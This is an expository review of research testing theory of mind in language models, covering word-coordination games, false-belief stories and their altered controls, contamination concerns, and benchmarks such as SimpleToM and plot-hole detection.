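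In the asymmetric condition, the tailor knows that the other player is a surgeon, but the surgeon doesn't know that the other player is a tailor, and both are aware of this. The tailor might still be drawn to "stitches", but the surgeon can't know that the word relates to the other player's profession. The only profession both players know about is the surgeon's, and "scalpel" fits it best. To choose it, the tailor has to leave its own profession out of the belief it attributes to the surgeon.

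If the tailor and the surgeon don't know each other's profession, they have only the list of words in common. The tailor has no reason to expect a stranger to choose "fabric", and the surgeon has no reason to expect one to choose "scalpel". Rocca and colleagues take "bicycle" to be the right answer because it has no link to either profession. Either player can pick it out from the list alone, since every other word is related to at least one more on the list.

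The table compares four ways of choosing, with the tailor's word first and the surgeon's second.

| How the players choose | Both professions known | Only the surgeon's known to both | Neither known |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word for one's own profession | fabric, scalpel | fabric, scalpel | fabric, scalpel |
| The word that best fits every profession one knows about | stitches, stitches | stitches, scalpel | fabric, scalpel |
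| The word that best fits what both players know | stitches, stitches | scalpel, scalpel | bicycle, bicycle |
| The word unrelated to the rest | bicycle, bicycle | bicycle, bicycle | bicycle, bicycle |

A player can succeed in the first condition by finding a word that fits both professions, without considering what the other player knows. In the asymmetric condition, only the tailor's choice is informative, because a surgeon would choose "scalpel" even if it considered only its own work. The rule in the last row wins every game without perspective taking, so Rocca and colleagues separate matches on the expected word from other matches.

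### What the models chose

Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models on ten scenarios. They ran each scenario in all three conditions with three kinds of prompt, which told the model to give only an answer, to think step by step, or to consider what each player knew. That makes 90 games per model and 1,260 in all.

Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word in nearly every game in the first two conditions, whichever prompt it received. Most of the other models matched on the expected word in at most half of the games, even when both professions were known. In the asymmetric condition, they typically matched on it in 20 to 30 per cent of games.

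These models' scores of 20 to 30 per cent are no evidence that the player with more information considered what its partner lacked, even though two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word only about 6 per cent of the time. If the surgeon always chose its own word and the tailor chose at random, they would match on "scalpel" 25 per cent of the time. Most failures came from the player with more information choosing its own word or the shared one.

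When neither profession was known, nearly all the models failed with the first two prompts, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled. With the prompt about what each player knew, most models still matched on the expected word in only 10 to 30 per cent of games. Usually at least one player chose the word for its own profession.

The models' written reasoning contains some egocentric errors. In an asymmetric game, one model playing the tailor wrote that the surgeon knew the tailor's profession, contrary to the prompt. Other models described both players' knowledge correctly but still failed to choose the same word, so tracking knowledge was not the only difficulty.

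Gemini 3.1 Pro's success is harder to interpret because it also wrote the scenarios and judged the reasoning. Judging could not have raised its score, since a game counts as a match only if the two words are identical. But it does weaken the error analysis, and Rocca and colleagues have not yet systematically checked that analysis against human judgements. Writing the scenarios may have given the model an advantage, because the words one copy picked to fit a profession are likely to be the words another copy would choose.

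Some of those words are debatable. In a scenario with a marine biologist and a maths teacher, "algebra" is the teacher's word and "school" is the shared one, but "school" arguably suits the teacher as well as "algebra" does. A model with different word associations could track exactly who knows what and still get this scenario wrong.

This advantage does not easily explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer between conditions. In the first two conditions, the tailor sees the same words and has the same information about both professions. Only the surgeon's knowledge differs, and that difference requires the tailor to switch from "stitches" to "scalpel". This is good evidence that the model used what it had read about its partner's knowledge, at least when the prompt spelled that knowledge out. But in this game the model never has to infer what its partner knows from what the partner has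 seen, and no player has a false belief.

Each model played only ten games for each combination of condition and prompt, and two of the ten scenarios are nearly the same, since both pair a tailor with a surgeon. Ten of the 14 models come from Google, where Rocca and colleagues work, and most of the 14 are small. The conclusion that only frontier models can do the task therefore rests on Gemini 3.1 Pro alone.

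The models also played only with copies of themselves. As in Hanabi, sharing the same habits makes cooperation easier, and Rocca and colleagues plan to pair different models. They have not tested people on the task, so it is not yet known how many human tailors and surgeons would choose "bicycle".

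## False-belief stories put to language models

In the word game with the tailor and the surgeon, the prompt stated what each player knew. A false-belief story doesn't, so a language model has to work it out from what each character has seen. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) tested models on 40 such tasks. Half were like the Sally and Anne story, a type psychologists call unexpected transfer.

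### One story and its controls

In one of these stories, John puts a cat in a basket, closes it and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box, closes the box and goes to work. John then comes home and wants to play with the cat. The model completes two sentences in separate runs. The correct word for the first, about what the cat jumps out of, is "box". If the model gets this wrong, it has probably lost track of the story. The correct word for the second, about where John will look for the cat, is "basket".

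The model could also answer "basket" without tracking what John knows. It might have learned that characters in such stories are always wrong, or it might repeat the cat's first location. Kosinski therefore used true-belief controls, in which small changes give John the right belief. In one, John is still in the room when Mark moves the cat to the box, and both leave afterwards, so John should look in the box. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered "basket" 99.4 per cent of the time in the original story and "box" every time in this control.

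The table compares the right answer about John with the answers that three shortcuts would give.

| Version of the story | Where John will look | Repeats the cat's first place | Assumes John is wrong | Always says "basket" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John is away when Mark moves the cat from basket to box | basket | basket | basket | basket |
| The same, with the basket and box swapped | box | box | box | basket |
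| John watches Mark move the cat to the box | box | basket | basket | basket |
| John is away, but Mark phones to tell him about the move | box | basket | basket | basket |
| Mark takes the cat out of the basket and puts it back | basket | basket | box | basket |

All three shortcuts give the right answer in the original story, and each fails at least two of the other versions. Kosinski also added reversed versions, which made eight scenarios per task. A model had to complete all 16 sentences correctly to solve the task.

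A model could still pass by using a longer rule, naming the cat's first place if John leaves before the move and nobody tells him about it, and otherwise naming the place where the cat is now. This rule comes close to describing what John has had the chance to learn, but it fails if he finds out in some other way, such as by noticing the cat's tail sticking out of the box.

### High scores and small changes in early 2023

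Kosinski posted his first results in February 2023 as *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, before he had added the true-belief controls. OpenAI's GPT-3 models improved with each release: davinci-001 solved about 40 per cent of tasks, davinci-002 70 per cent and davinci-003 (November 2022) 90 per cent. Kosinski suggested that the ability might be a by-product of learning language, because so much writing describes people with differing beliefs. The alternative, he argued, was that the classic tests do not measure theory of mind.

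His other 20 tasks were of a type called unexpected contents. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She reads the label but cannot see inside, so she should believe the bag contains chocolate.

Ullman (2023) replied the same month in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. He took one story of each type and altered it in four ways that should each have changed the answer, but davinci-003 kept giving the original answer.

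| Alteration | Wrong belief the model attributed | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | chocolate | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her the bag holds popcorn | chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate | 87% |
| Both of the cat's containers are transparent | the first container | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks round the room | the first container | 97% |
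| Mark phones John about the move | the first container | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat himself | the first container | 99% |

Ullman's popcorn stories are more convincing than the cat stories. The cat stories kept a sentence saying that John does not know what happened while he was away, even in the version where Mark has phoned to tell him. In the last version, the sentence says the same of Mark. This is literally true of him if nothing happened after he left, but it might confuse a human reader too.

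The model was sensitive to changes that carried no meaning. Ullman first reported that the transparent bag also reversed a second answer, about what Sam loves eating, given that she is delighted with her find. He later traced this to an accidental double space in his prompt. With a single space, the model gave "popcorn" a probability of 58 per cent, making it the more likely answer.

Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than an average score. If a machine answers 100 easy multiplication questions but cannot do 213 × 261, nobody should credit it with knowing 99 per cent of multiplication, because the failure suggests that it memorised the easy answers. Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of his 40 tasks, and that finding some white swans does not show that no black ones exist. He also thought that davinci-003 might have failed the transparent versions because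 it did not understand transparency.

Kosinski is right that two stories cannot establish a failure rate. But his claim was about a general ability, so failure on a whole class of simple changes to the stories matters a great deal, provided the failure is about what the characters know.

### Larger tests of the same models

In May 2023, Shapira, Levy and colleagues turned Ullman's examples into a larger test in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his questioner's body language.) They wrote up to four altered versions of each of Kosinski's false-belief stories and added true-belief versions, for a total of 183 questions. They also used five other sets of questions on social reasoning and tested 15 models in all.

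On several of the six sets, the best model did about as well as a program that always gives the most common answer. Scores fell on the altered stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each got only 18.8 per cent right when the container in an unexpected-contents story was transparent. Choosing at random between the contents and the label would give 50 per cent, so the models were consistently following the label rather than guessing.

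Kosinski revised his stories and added the controls at his reviewers' suggestion. Davinci-003's score fell from 90 to 60 per cent with the new wording and to 20 per cent with the controls, so most of its original success had not depended on what the characters knew. GPT-4's score fell less, from 95 to 75 per cent. It solved 90 per cent of the unexpected-contents tasks and 60 per cent of the transfer tasks. Kosinski compared its overall score with that of six-year-olds in 178 earlier studies, which scored children less strictly.

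The strict scoring widens the gap between models. If errors were independent, a model that completed about 98 per cent of the sentences correctly would solve 75 per cent of the tasks, and one that completed about 90 per cent correctly would solve 20 per cent. Errors probably cluster in particular controls, so these figures are only rough.

Kosinski also fed GPT-4 the stories one sentence at a time. In the popcorn story, it first predicted that Sam would know the bag held popcorn. Its prediction began to shift to "chocolate" after the story mentioned the label, and became certain after Sam decided not to look inside. A model that tracks Sam's belief would be expected to change its predictions this way. The cat story is less informative, because GPT-4 predicted "basket" from the point where John put the cat there until the end. A model that repeated the cat's first location would have done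 the same.

The new controls included a version in which Sam opens the bag and looks inside, and GPT-4 usually answered it correctly. None of them used a transparent container. GPT-4 evidently used the fact that Sam had looked inside, but in the other test it failed to conclude that she could see into a transparent bag. The two tests also asked different questions, so the wording may account for some of the difference in results.

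Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave models and 1,907 people a wider set of tests in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. GPT-4 models matched or beat people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but struggled to recognise a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful or awkward without realising it. Meta's LLaMA2 models beat people only on the faux pas test.

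Faux pas test scores can overstate or understate a model's ability. Someone who commits a faux pas is unaware of something, so a model biased toward answering that the speaker didn't know will score well. Such a bias may explain LLaMA2's advantage, which proved illusory when Strachan and colleagues varied how likely it was that the speaker knew. The GPT models could make the inference but lost points for overly cautious answers that didn't commit to a conclusion.

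### What the transparent bag tests

A model that gets the transparent-bag story wrong might not understand transparency, might not realise that Sam looks at the bag, or might not connect looking at something with knowing what it is. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) separated these possibilities by adding one missing step to the story at a time. They used 14 stories and ran each version 20 times per model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

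| What the story adds to the transparent container | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22 | 20 |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19 | 20 |
| After reading the label, the character looks at the container | 37 | 40 |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27 |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56 |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 54 | 90 |

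Explaining that people could see into the container made no difference, which counts against Kosinski's suggestion about transparency, at least for these two models. Stating that the character looked at it helped a little. GPT-4 improved greatly when the story said she recognised the contents. The version about recognising the label has almost the same wording, so the extra sentence alone does not explain the gain. GPT-3.5 remained only slightly above chance, which suggests it also lacked other steps.

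Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, argue from these results that many of the errors come from a poor grasp of the world rather than a failure to represent beliefs. That seems too generous, because judging that someone who looks at an object knows about it is level 1 perspective taking, and the last version of the story spares the model that judgement. GPT-4 could use what a character knew when the story stated it, but often failed to infer it from what the character could see. Pi and colleagues say that such inferences are arguably a crucial part of theory of mind. They also argue that GPT-4 was doing more than matching familiar text, because the versions it passed were no closer to the standard story than those it failed.

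*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) cites an experiment in which people also did worse on altered stories, although the models did significantly worse than the people. Researchers who assume that people would always succeed may therefore mistake a story's difficulty for a missing ability in the model.

Written stories create a further problem because a writer who mentions a label seems to have a reason for doing so, whereas a child watching a puppet show can ignore an irrelevant one. In one of Shapira and colleagues' stories, a hard drive of audio files is "confusingly" labelled as video, and then the engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label. Hu, Sosa and Ullman point out that "confusingly" already suggests that someone will be confused. A model may follow this hint when it should follow the boss's instruction.

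One partial remedy is to check comprehension separately. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) does this with true-belief stories as a baseline. A model that fails those may simply not have understood the story. But passing them does not show that it understood every detail of an altered false-belief story, so researchers still need a version of that story with the missing step filled in, as Pi and colleagues had.

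### Several questions about one knowledge state

Another way to test for a shortcut is to ask what someone knows in several different ways and check whether the model's answers are consistent. FANToM, a 2023 test by Kim, Sclar and colleagues, does this using conversations in which some people have information that others lack.

Suppose Ana leaves a group chat and the others then discuss the name of Ben's new dog. A tester can ask a language model whether Ana knows the name, what she would say if asked for it, and which members of the group could give it. All three answers depend on Ana having missed the discussion. If the model answers that Ana does not know the name but lists her among those who could give it, its first answer did not come from a stable record of what she knows.

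A model has to be both consistent and correct about people who missed something. If it treated everyone as knowing everything, it would answer all three questions consistently and get them all wrong. According to Hu, Sosa and Ullman, the models that Kim and colleagues tested did poorly, even with extra training or step-by-step reasoning.

Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, ask about a belief at different times. In one of their conversations, Alex assumes that a restaurant accepts same-day bookings and then learns that it needs 24 hours' notice. The questions cover what Alex believed before he learned this, what he believes now, and when he changed his mind. The full test has 5,794 questions, each with four possible answers.

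Six models scored between 35.7 and 63.3 per cent overall. They were generally good at identifying a character's current belief but much worse at recalling the earlier one. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the newer belief interfering with memory of the older one. In the restaurant example, though, Alex's new belief is also true, so a model could name it by giving the facts. His old belief was false, so asking about it is a false-belief question set in the past, and an egocentric error could produce the same pattern there. But the models found recalling the earlier belief harder than answering the study's ordinary false-belief questions, so egocentric error is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The models tested, such as LLaMA 3.3 and GPT-4o-mini, were already old by 2026.

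### The same answers or the same computation

Hu, Sosa and Ullman think that much of the dispute comes from two ideas of what it means to have a theory of mind. One requires a model to infer the same mental state from an actor's action as a person would, and the other requires it to use the same computation as a person. They note that favourable studies usually apply the first standard, while the critics use altered stories to test for the second.

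The best argument for the first standard is that behaviour is what affects other people. Someone who relies on an assistant to notice that a colleague missed a meeting needs it to be right, however it reaches the answer. Behaviour is also our main evidence about children and chimpanzees, so requiring more of a model can look like a double standard. Kosinski similarly argues that machines behaving as if they had a theory of mind would matter even to people who deny that the machines have one. But a test of reliable behaviour has to include the altered stories as well as the standard ones, because real conversations contain details that no standard story covers.

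The best argument for the second standard is that researchers need to know what kind of process produces a model's answers to predict how it will answer new questions. Theory of mind applies to so many situations that nobody can test them all. Hu, Sosa and Ullman compare this with multiplication. A lookup table that gains an entry after each mistake will answer more and more questions correctly, but it will never have learned to multiply. Hu, Sosa and Ullman favour the second standard and recommend tests that change the events but keep the principle the same.

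Ullman used the same distinction to answer Kosinski's dilemma. He argued that a test can be valid for children but not for models, because children receive far less language and we have reason to think that their minds work differently. Memorising thousands of similar stories may explain why a model passes, but it is not a plausible explanation for a child.

The second standard is hard to apply because psychologists disagree about how people take another's perspective. People may reason from a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or read mental states more directly from visible cues. To take another's perspective, a model must attribute a belief to the other agent and keep it separate from its own. This requires more than matching people's answers, but the model doesn't have to compute them the way people do.

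Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tried to infer the process behind players' choices in repeated games. In one game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The researchers fitted several formulas to each player's choices. In one, the player repeats choices that were rewarded. In another, the player predicts the opponent's next choice from past ones, and in a third, the player also anticipates how the opponent will react. The third fitted human choices best. GPT-5 earned about as much as people in this game and outperformed them at rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication.

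This reveals more about the computation than a score alone, but a formula may fit well only compared with the others tested. A model can also play better without making better predictions. Gemini 2.0 Flash earned an average of 14.2 with an ordinary prompt and 22.4 when the prompt told it to predict the opponent first, although its predictions were worse than chance. Studies of a network's internal activity address whether it represents another agent's beliefs at all.

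### What a high score shows in 2026

Davinci-003 and GPT-4 are old models, so their failures should not be taken as evidence about the models of 2026. Direct evidence about those newer models is scarce. Keller and Eisenmann's July 2026 account of the dispute still relies mainly on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Rocca and colleagues used a word game that involves no false beliefs, so their results cannot supply the missing evidence. Ullman expected later models to pass his altered stories, but argued that success would not settle the question.

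His reason was contamination, the presence of test questions or close variants of them in a model's training text. As a precaution, Kosinski had a research assistant who did not know his hypothesis write the stories in August 2021, and the training data for the models he tested ended before September 2021. The exact stories were therefore new to the models, but the Sally and Anne format was not. Web text used to train models since February 2023 may also include Kosinski's stories, Ullman's alterations and the right answers. Ullman acknowledged in a footnote that his own paper would probably cause this problem for future researchers.

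Critics have raised the same problem with Strachan and colleagues' results, because many of the tasks came from earlier publications. Keller and Eisenmann's review describes a later test by Chen and colleagues, who wrote their questions from scratch. Large models still did better than chance, but GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people on every task. The comparison suggests that familiar questions had inflated the earlier scores, although the two tests may also differ in difficulty. The review also describes work by van Duijn and colleagues, in which GPT-4 passed a standard question about what one character thinks another believes but did not always pass when the story took a different form.

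Kosinski answers that some exposure is unavoidable and even necessary, since children also seem to learn about minds from stories and conversation. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a model must acquire the ability from nothing, but it does not show that a model has learned more than the format. His second, stronger reply is that a memorised ending would be wrong in the true-belief controls and the reversed versions, so a model would have to adapt it to what the characters know. That was persuasive while the controls were new, but a model can now learn them from published papers too.

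In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) suggest that researchers study models as they have studied animals, by ruling out simpler explanations such as learned associations and building a case from several kinds of evidence. Some of these associations have nothing to do with psychology tests. Hu, Sosa and Ullman imagine a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could say that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually there. If the story starts with the fork in the bedroom and Sally moves it to the kitchen, the same association gives the wrong answer.

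Writing new stories does not solve the problem for long. Companies can update a model with the questions it has failed, which Hu, Sosa and Ullman call "training away". The model then seems to improve, although it may only have memorized more answers. They recommend testing openly available models that cannot be changed between tests. The stories also have to be newer than the model's training text, because even an unchanged model may have been trained on older ones. *CogToM* (2026) still includes the classic transfer and contents tasks in a larger set, and *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) repeats an earlier call for tests that resist contamination.

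A high score on published stories therefore shows that a model can produce the expected answers to a very familiar kind of question. The evidence is better if the stories are new and come in near-identical pairs with opposite answers, and the model gets both right. The pairing is essential because a model that always answers with the label on the bag would score 100 per cent on the standard popcorn stories and zero on those with a transparent bag. On a test with nine standard stories for every transparent-bag story, that model would score 90 per cent without taking into account what Sam could see.

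## Using what a character does not know to predict action

The stories about John's cat and Sam's popcorn prompt a language model to consider what someone knows. Some of the questions mention a belief, and even when they don't, the story itself is a strong hint because somebody leaves and an object moves. People rarely give an assistant such hints. Someone who asks it to draft a message to a colleague who missed a meeting will not also ask what the colleague knows. The assistant has to notice that the colleague's knowledge matters and write the message accordingly.

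### Three questions about a can of crisps

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, compared knowing with using in 1,147 stories of two sentences each. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story comes with three questions:

- Mental state: is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Behaviour: will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
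- Judgement: Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable?

The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "notices", so a model has to work out that nobody can see inside a closed can. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that all three human checkers accepted. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the 21 models they tested. Random guessing would average 50 per cent on each question.

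| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.8 | 22.1 | 49.3 |

GPT-4o nearly always recognised that Mary was unaware of the mould, but it did no better than chance at predicting what she would do. When asked whether her action was reasonable, it scored too far below 50 per cent to have been guessing. It usually judged Mary as if she had known about the mould, which is an egocentric error. The word "reasonable" is slightly ambiguous, since people sometimes use it to describe how a choice turned out, but when Gu and colleagues tried other wordings on three leading models, none scored above 30 per cent. People who answered the same questions about 50 of the stories showed a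 much smaller drop in accuracy.

The mental-state scores are less impressive than they look because the character is unaware in every story, so a model that always answered "no" would score 100 per cent. A bias towards "no" would explain why the very small Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8 per cent while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1. Matching stories in which Mary has found the mould would have revealed such a bias. Part of the measured gap may therefore arise because a bias towards "no" raises scores only on the mental-state question.

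### Predicting a move and responding to it

In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) define literal theory of mind as the ability to predict another agent's behaviour, and functional theory of mind as the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that agent. By their definition, SimpleToM's behaviour question still tests literal theory of mind, because the model has to predict what Mary will do but doesn't have to do anything itself.

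They had models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. Against one that always plays rock, the best strategy is to play paper. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measured functional theory of mind by regret, the points a player misses by not playing the best strategy:

regret = Σₜ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here r*ₜ is what the best strategy earns in round t, and rₜ is what the player earned. A player that chooses at random averages 0 points, so its regret is 1 per round. The last column of the table shows what the regret would have been if the player had always made the winning reply to its own prediction.

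| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program that learns from past rounds | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

Llama-2 predicted the opponent's move 92 per cent of the time but played only a little better than chance, and its predictions had almost no influence on its play. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, played almost perfectly but predicted badly, perhaps because a player can win this game by repeating whatever has been earning points. When the opponent responded to DeepSeek-R1's moves, the model's regret rose to 0.906.

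This game shows that a model's stated view of another agent may have little to do with what the model then does, though it does not test perspective taking, because neither player has information that the other lacks. In the word game with the tailor and the surgeon, some models likewise described both players' knowledge correctly but failed to match their partner. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the "knowing-doing gap".

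A model's answers can also be inconsistent when it only has to answer questions. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's predictions of what people would do did not fit its inferences about the mental states behind their actions, even within a single scenario. Its predictions also became less accurate when the researchers moved the same logical problem to a different setting.

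### A dog, its owner and an injured stranger

*Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer large language models on more varied stories. In one, Mark throws a stick into the trees for his dog, Rufus. Deeper in the brush, Rufus stops beside someone who is bleeding and barely conscious. Mark checks the time and calls the dog, but Rufus hasn't brought back the stick. The question is whether Mark will next look for Rufus or call 911 to save the injured person.

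Mark can't see the injured person, so he will look for Rufus. To predict this, the model has to leave out a fact that Mark doesn't know. It can't look for an outdated belief in the text, as it could with John in the story about the cat, because Mark doesn't have one.

Yang and colleagues made 500 of these questions from stories that people had posted on two websites. They had GPT-5 find or add a fact that a character could not know, then write one action that fits the character's ignorance and another that would make sense only if the character knew it. Human checkers revised about 40 per cent of the material. The finished stories average 93 words, so answering correctly doesn't require remembering much.

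People chose the right action 92 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best model at 69 per cent, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 67 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 66. GPT-5.4 scored 61 per cent, and GPT-4o, at 49, did no better than guessing. More reasoning made little difference. GPT-5 scored 57 per cent at its low reasoning setting and 58 at its high one. The models scored similarly when they wrote their own predictions instead of choosing between two, so seeing the wrong option did not cause them to predict a 911 call.

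### Characters who know too much

In a second task, the models had to find a plot hole, a place where a character acts on knowledge they could not have. In one story, a girl called Beatrice does chores for an old woman and privately thinks of them as "secret witch training". Later, the Duke uses her exact phrase, although nobody has told it to him. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all reported that the story had no logical errors.

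The test has 500 flawed stories and 500 sound ones, averaging 601 words. The table shows the percentage of stories that people and models classified correctly.

| | Sound stories | Flawed stories | All stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82 | 70 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88 | 48 | 68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93 | 27 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28 | 86 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 92 | 10 | 51 |

GPT-4o accepted nearly everything and Gemini 3 Pro objected to nearly everything, so their overall scores are a poor measure of how well they track knowledge. Some of Gemini's objections were also unrelated to knowledge. In a story where a man marries and "did not see or speak to Ellie again", Gemini reported a contradiction because he and Ellie meet thirty years later.

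Yang and colleagues also asked the models to quote the faulty sentences, and measured the overlap between the quoted sentences and the actual faulty ones on a scale from 0 to 1. On flawed stories, GPT-5.4 scored 0.12. Its score rose to only 0.30 when the researchers highlighted both the faulty event and the passage containing the knowledge the character should not have had, and to 0.61 when they also told it to consider what the character could know. Highlighting alone raised people's scores from 0.61 to 0.86. Finding the relevant passages was therefore only part of the models' difficulty. They also did not treat a character's knowledge as a possible source of inconsistency until the researchers pointed this out.

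### Unable to track knowledge, or unaware that it matters

When Yang and colleagues made the same change to the questions about what a character will do next, instructing the models to focus on what the characters knew, accuracy rose by 14.8 percentage points on average, and the best model reached 85 per cent. GPT-5.4 improved the most. Overall accuracy on the plot-hole task rose by 12.6 points.

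Yang and colleagues conclude that the models do not yet understand how people's actions depend on what they know. But a model that lacked this understanding should have gained little from an instruction to consider what the character knows. The models may instead be able to track what Mark knows but fail to recognise that they need to do so when predicting what he will do next. The method used to create the questions supports this explanation. GPT-5 wrote the first version of every question, including the action that fits the character's ignorance, yet answered only 58 per cent of the finished questions correctly. Writing a question is easier in one respect, because the writer can choose the fact, but GPT-5 could not have written usable pairs of actions without some grasp of how knowledge affects behaviour.

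Gu and colleagues made finer distinctions between the possible kinds of help. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from two models in their study.

| Help given | GPT-4o: behaviour | GPT-4o: judgement | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: behaviour | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 15.3 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| "Think step by step" | 62.8 | 39.2 | 77.2 | 39.4 |
| Reminder of its own answer about awareness | 82.8 | 42.2 | 96.9 | 84.1 |
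| Step by step, considering what each person is aware of | 87.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 77.8 |
| The reminder and the more specific prompt together | 93.5 | 94.7 | 96.9 | 96.5 |

Encouraging the model to reason in general was not enough to make it consider what a character knew. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox that has a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the neighbour would mainly be concerned about safety and would call animal control, but it never considered whether he knew about the snake. With the more specific prompt, which did not say who was unaware of what, it noted that he did not know about the snake. It evidently could work this out, but did so only when prompted to consider awareness.

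The improvement may overstate this ability. In SimpleToM and in Yang and colleagues' next-action questions, the character always lacks the crucial fact. A model instructed to consider knowledge could therefore be right every time by adopting the crude rule that the character never knows the surprising thing. A fair test would add stories in which Mark follows the barking and finds the injured person, so that calling 911 becomes the right answer. The plot-hole task partly avoids this problem because half of its stories are sound, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50 per cent. The improvement there is harder to attribute to a crude rule, although the instruction also specified what kind of error to look for.

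Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested the two explanations, which they call "capacity limitation" and "latent competence". On SimpleToM's behaviour questions, a reminder about the character's mental state raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from 28.9 to 63.2 per cent. Showing it an answered example from the same type of scenario raised its accuracy to 66.0 per cent, but its accuracy on judgement questions fell from 26.2 to 14.0 per cent. If the example had only drawn the model's attention to what the character knew, both scores should have risen. Saxena and colleagues conclude that ordinary testing underestimates what models can do, but they do not rule out a limit on capacity, noting that help which improves a score may supply something the model lacked.

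Some errors do look like failures to track knowledge. In one of Yang and colleagues' stories, the narrator finds a green button whose symbols mean "Double-press Recall", but cannot read them. Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 both predicted that the narrator would press it twice. Both considered what the narrator knew, but wrongly concluded that the narrator understood the button. The story is slightly unfair because the narrator also tells the reader what the symbols mean.

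Another possible explanation for some of the errors, though not all, is that models continue the story as a writer would. A writer who mentions a bleeding stranger in the bushes usually intends someone to find him, so "call 911" is a sensible guess about what happens next. The explanation does not fit another story, in which a vampire has put a binding spell on a rug and a visiting hunter has set his blade aside to talk. A writer would probably have the hunter walk into the trap, which is also what his ignorance of the spell implies, but GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B predicted that he would pick up his blade and stay away from the rug. It also does not fit SimpleToM's judgement question, which does not involve continuing the story and which most of the leading models did worst on.

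Knowledge of fiction can also produce right answers. Gemini 3 Pro's explanations for two of its correct predictions were based partly on "dramatic irony", the device in which readers know something a character doesn't. A model that recognises this device may do well on stories but still fail to account for what a real colleague doesn't know.

The evidence suggests that models often fail to recognise when a character's knowledge matters, and sometimes fail to work out what the character knows. This is still a serious weakness, because users who do not realise that the model needs a reminder will not give it one.

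### The comparison with people and chimpanzees

Yang and colleagues' human scores come from two annotators, who answered 50 questions per task. With 50 answers, their score of 92 per cent on predicting actions is compatible with a true rate of about 81 to 97 per cent. People were clearly better at this task than the models without the instruction, but not clearly better than the best model with it, which scored 85 per cent. On the plot-hole task, the range for people is about 63 to 86 per cent, which includes Claude Opus 4.5's score of 68 per cent.

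Some of the expected answers are also debatable. In one story, a bride secretly asks the DJ for an old song so that she can dance with a close friend after the toasts. The friend has promised to be at her wedding, gives her a small box after the ceremony and watches her head for the dance floor. The expected answer is that he slips out, since he doesn't know about the dance. But a guest who didn't know about the dance might well stay for the toasts. A model that predicted this would be marked wrong, even though it could have been right about what he knew.

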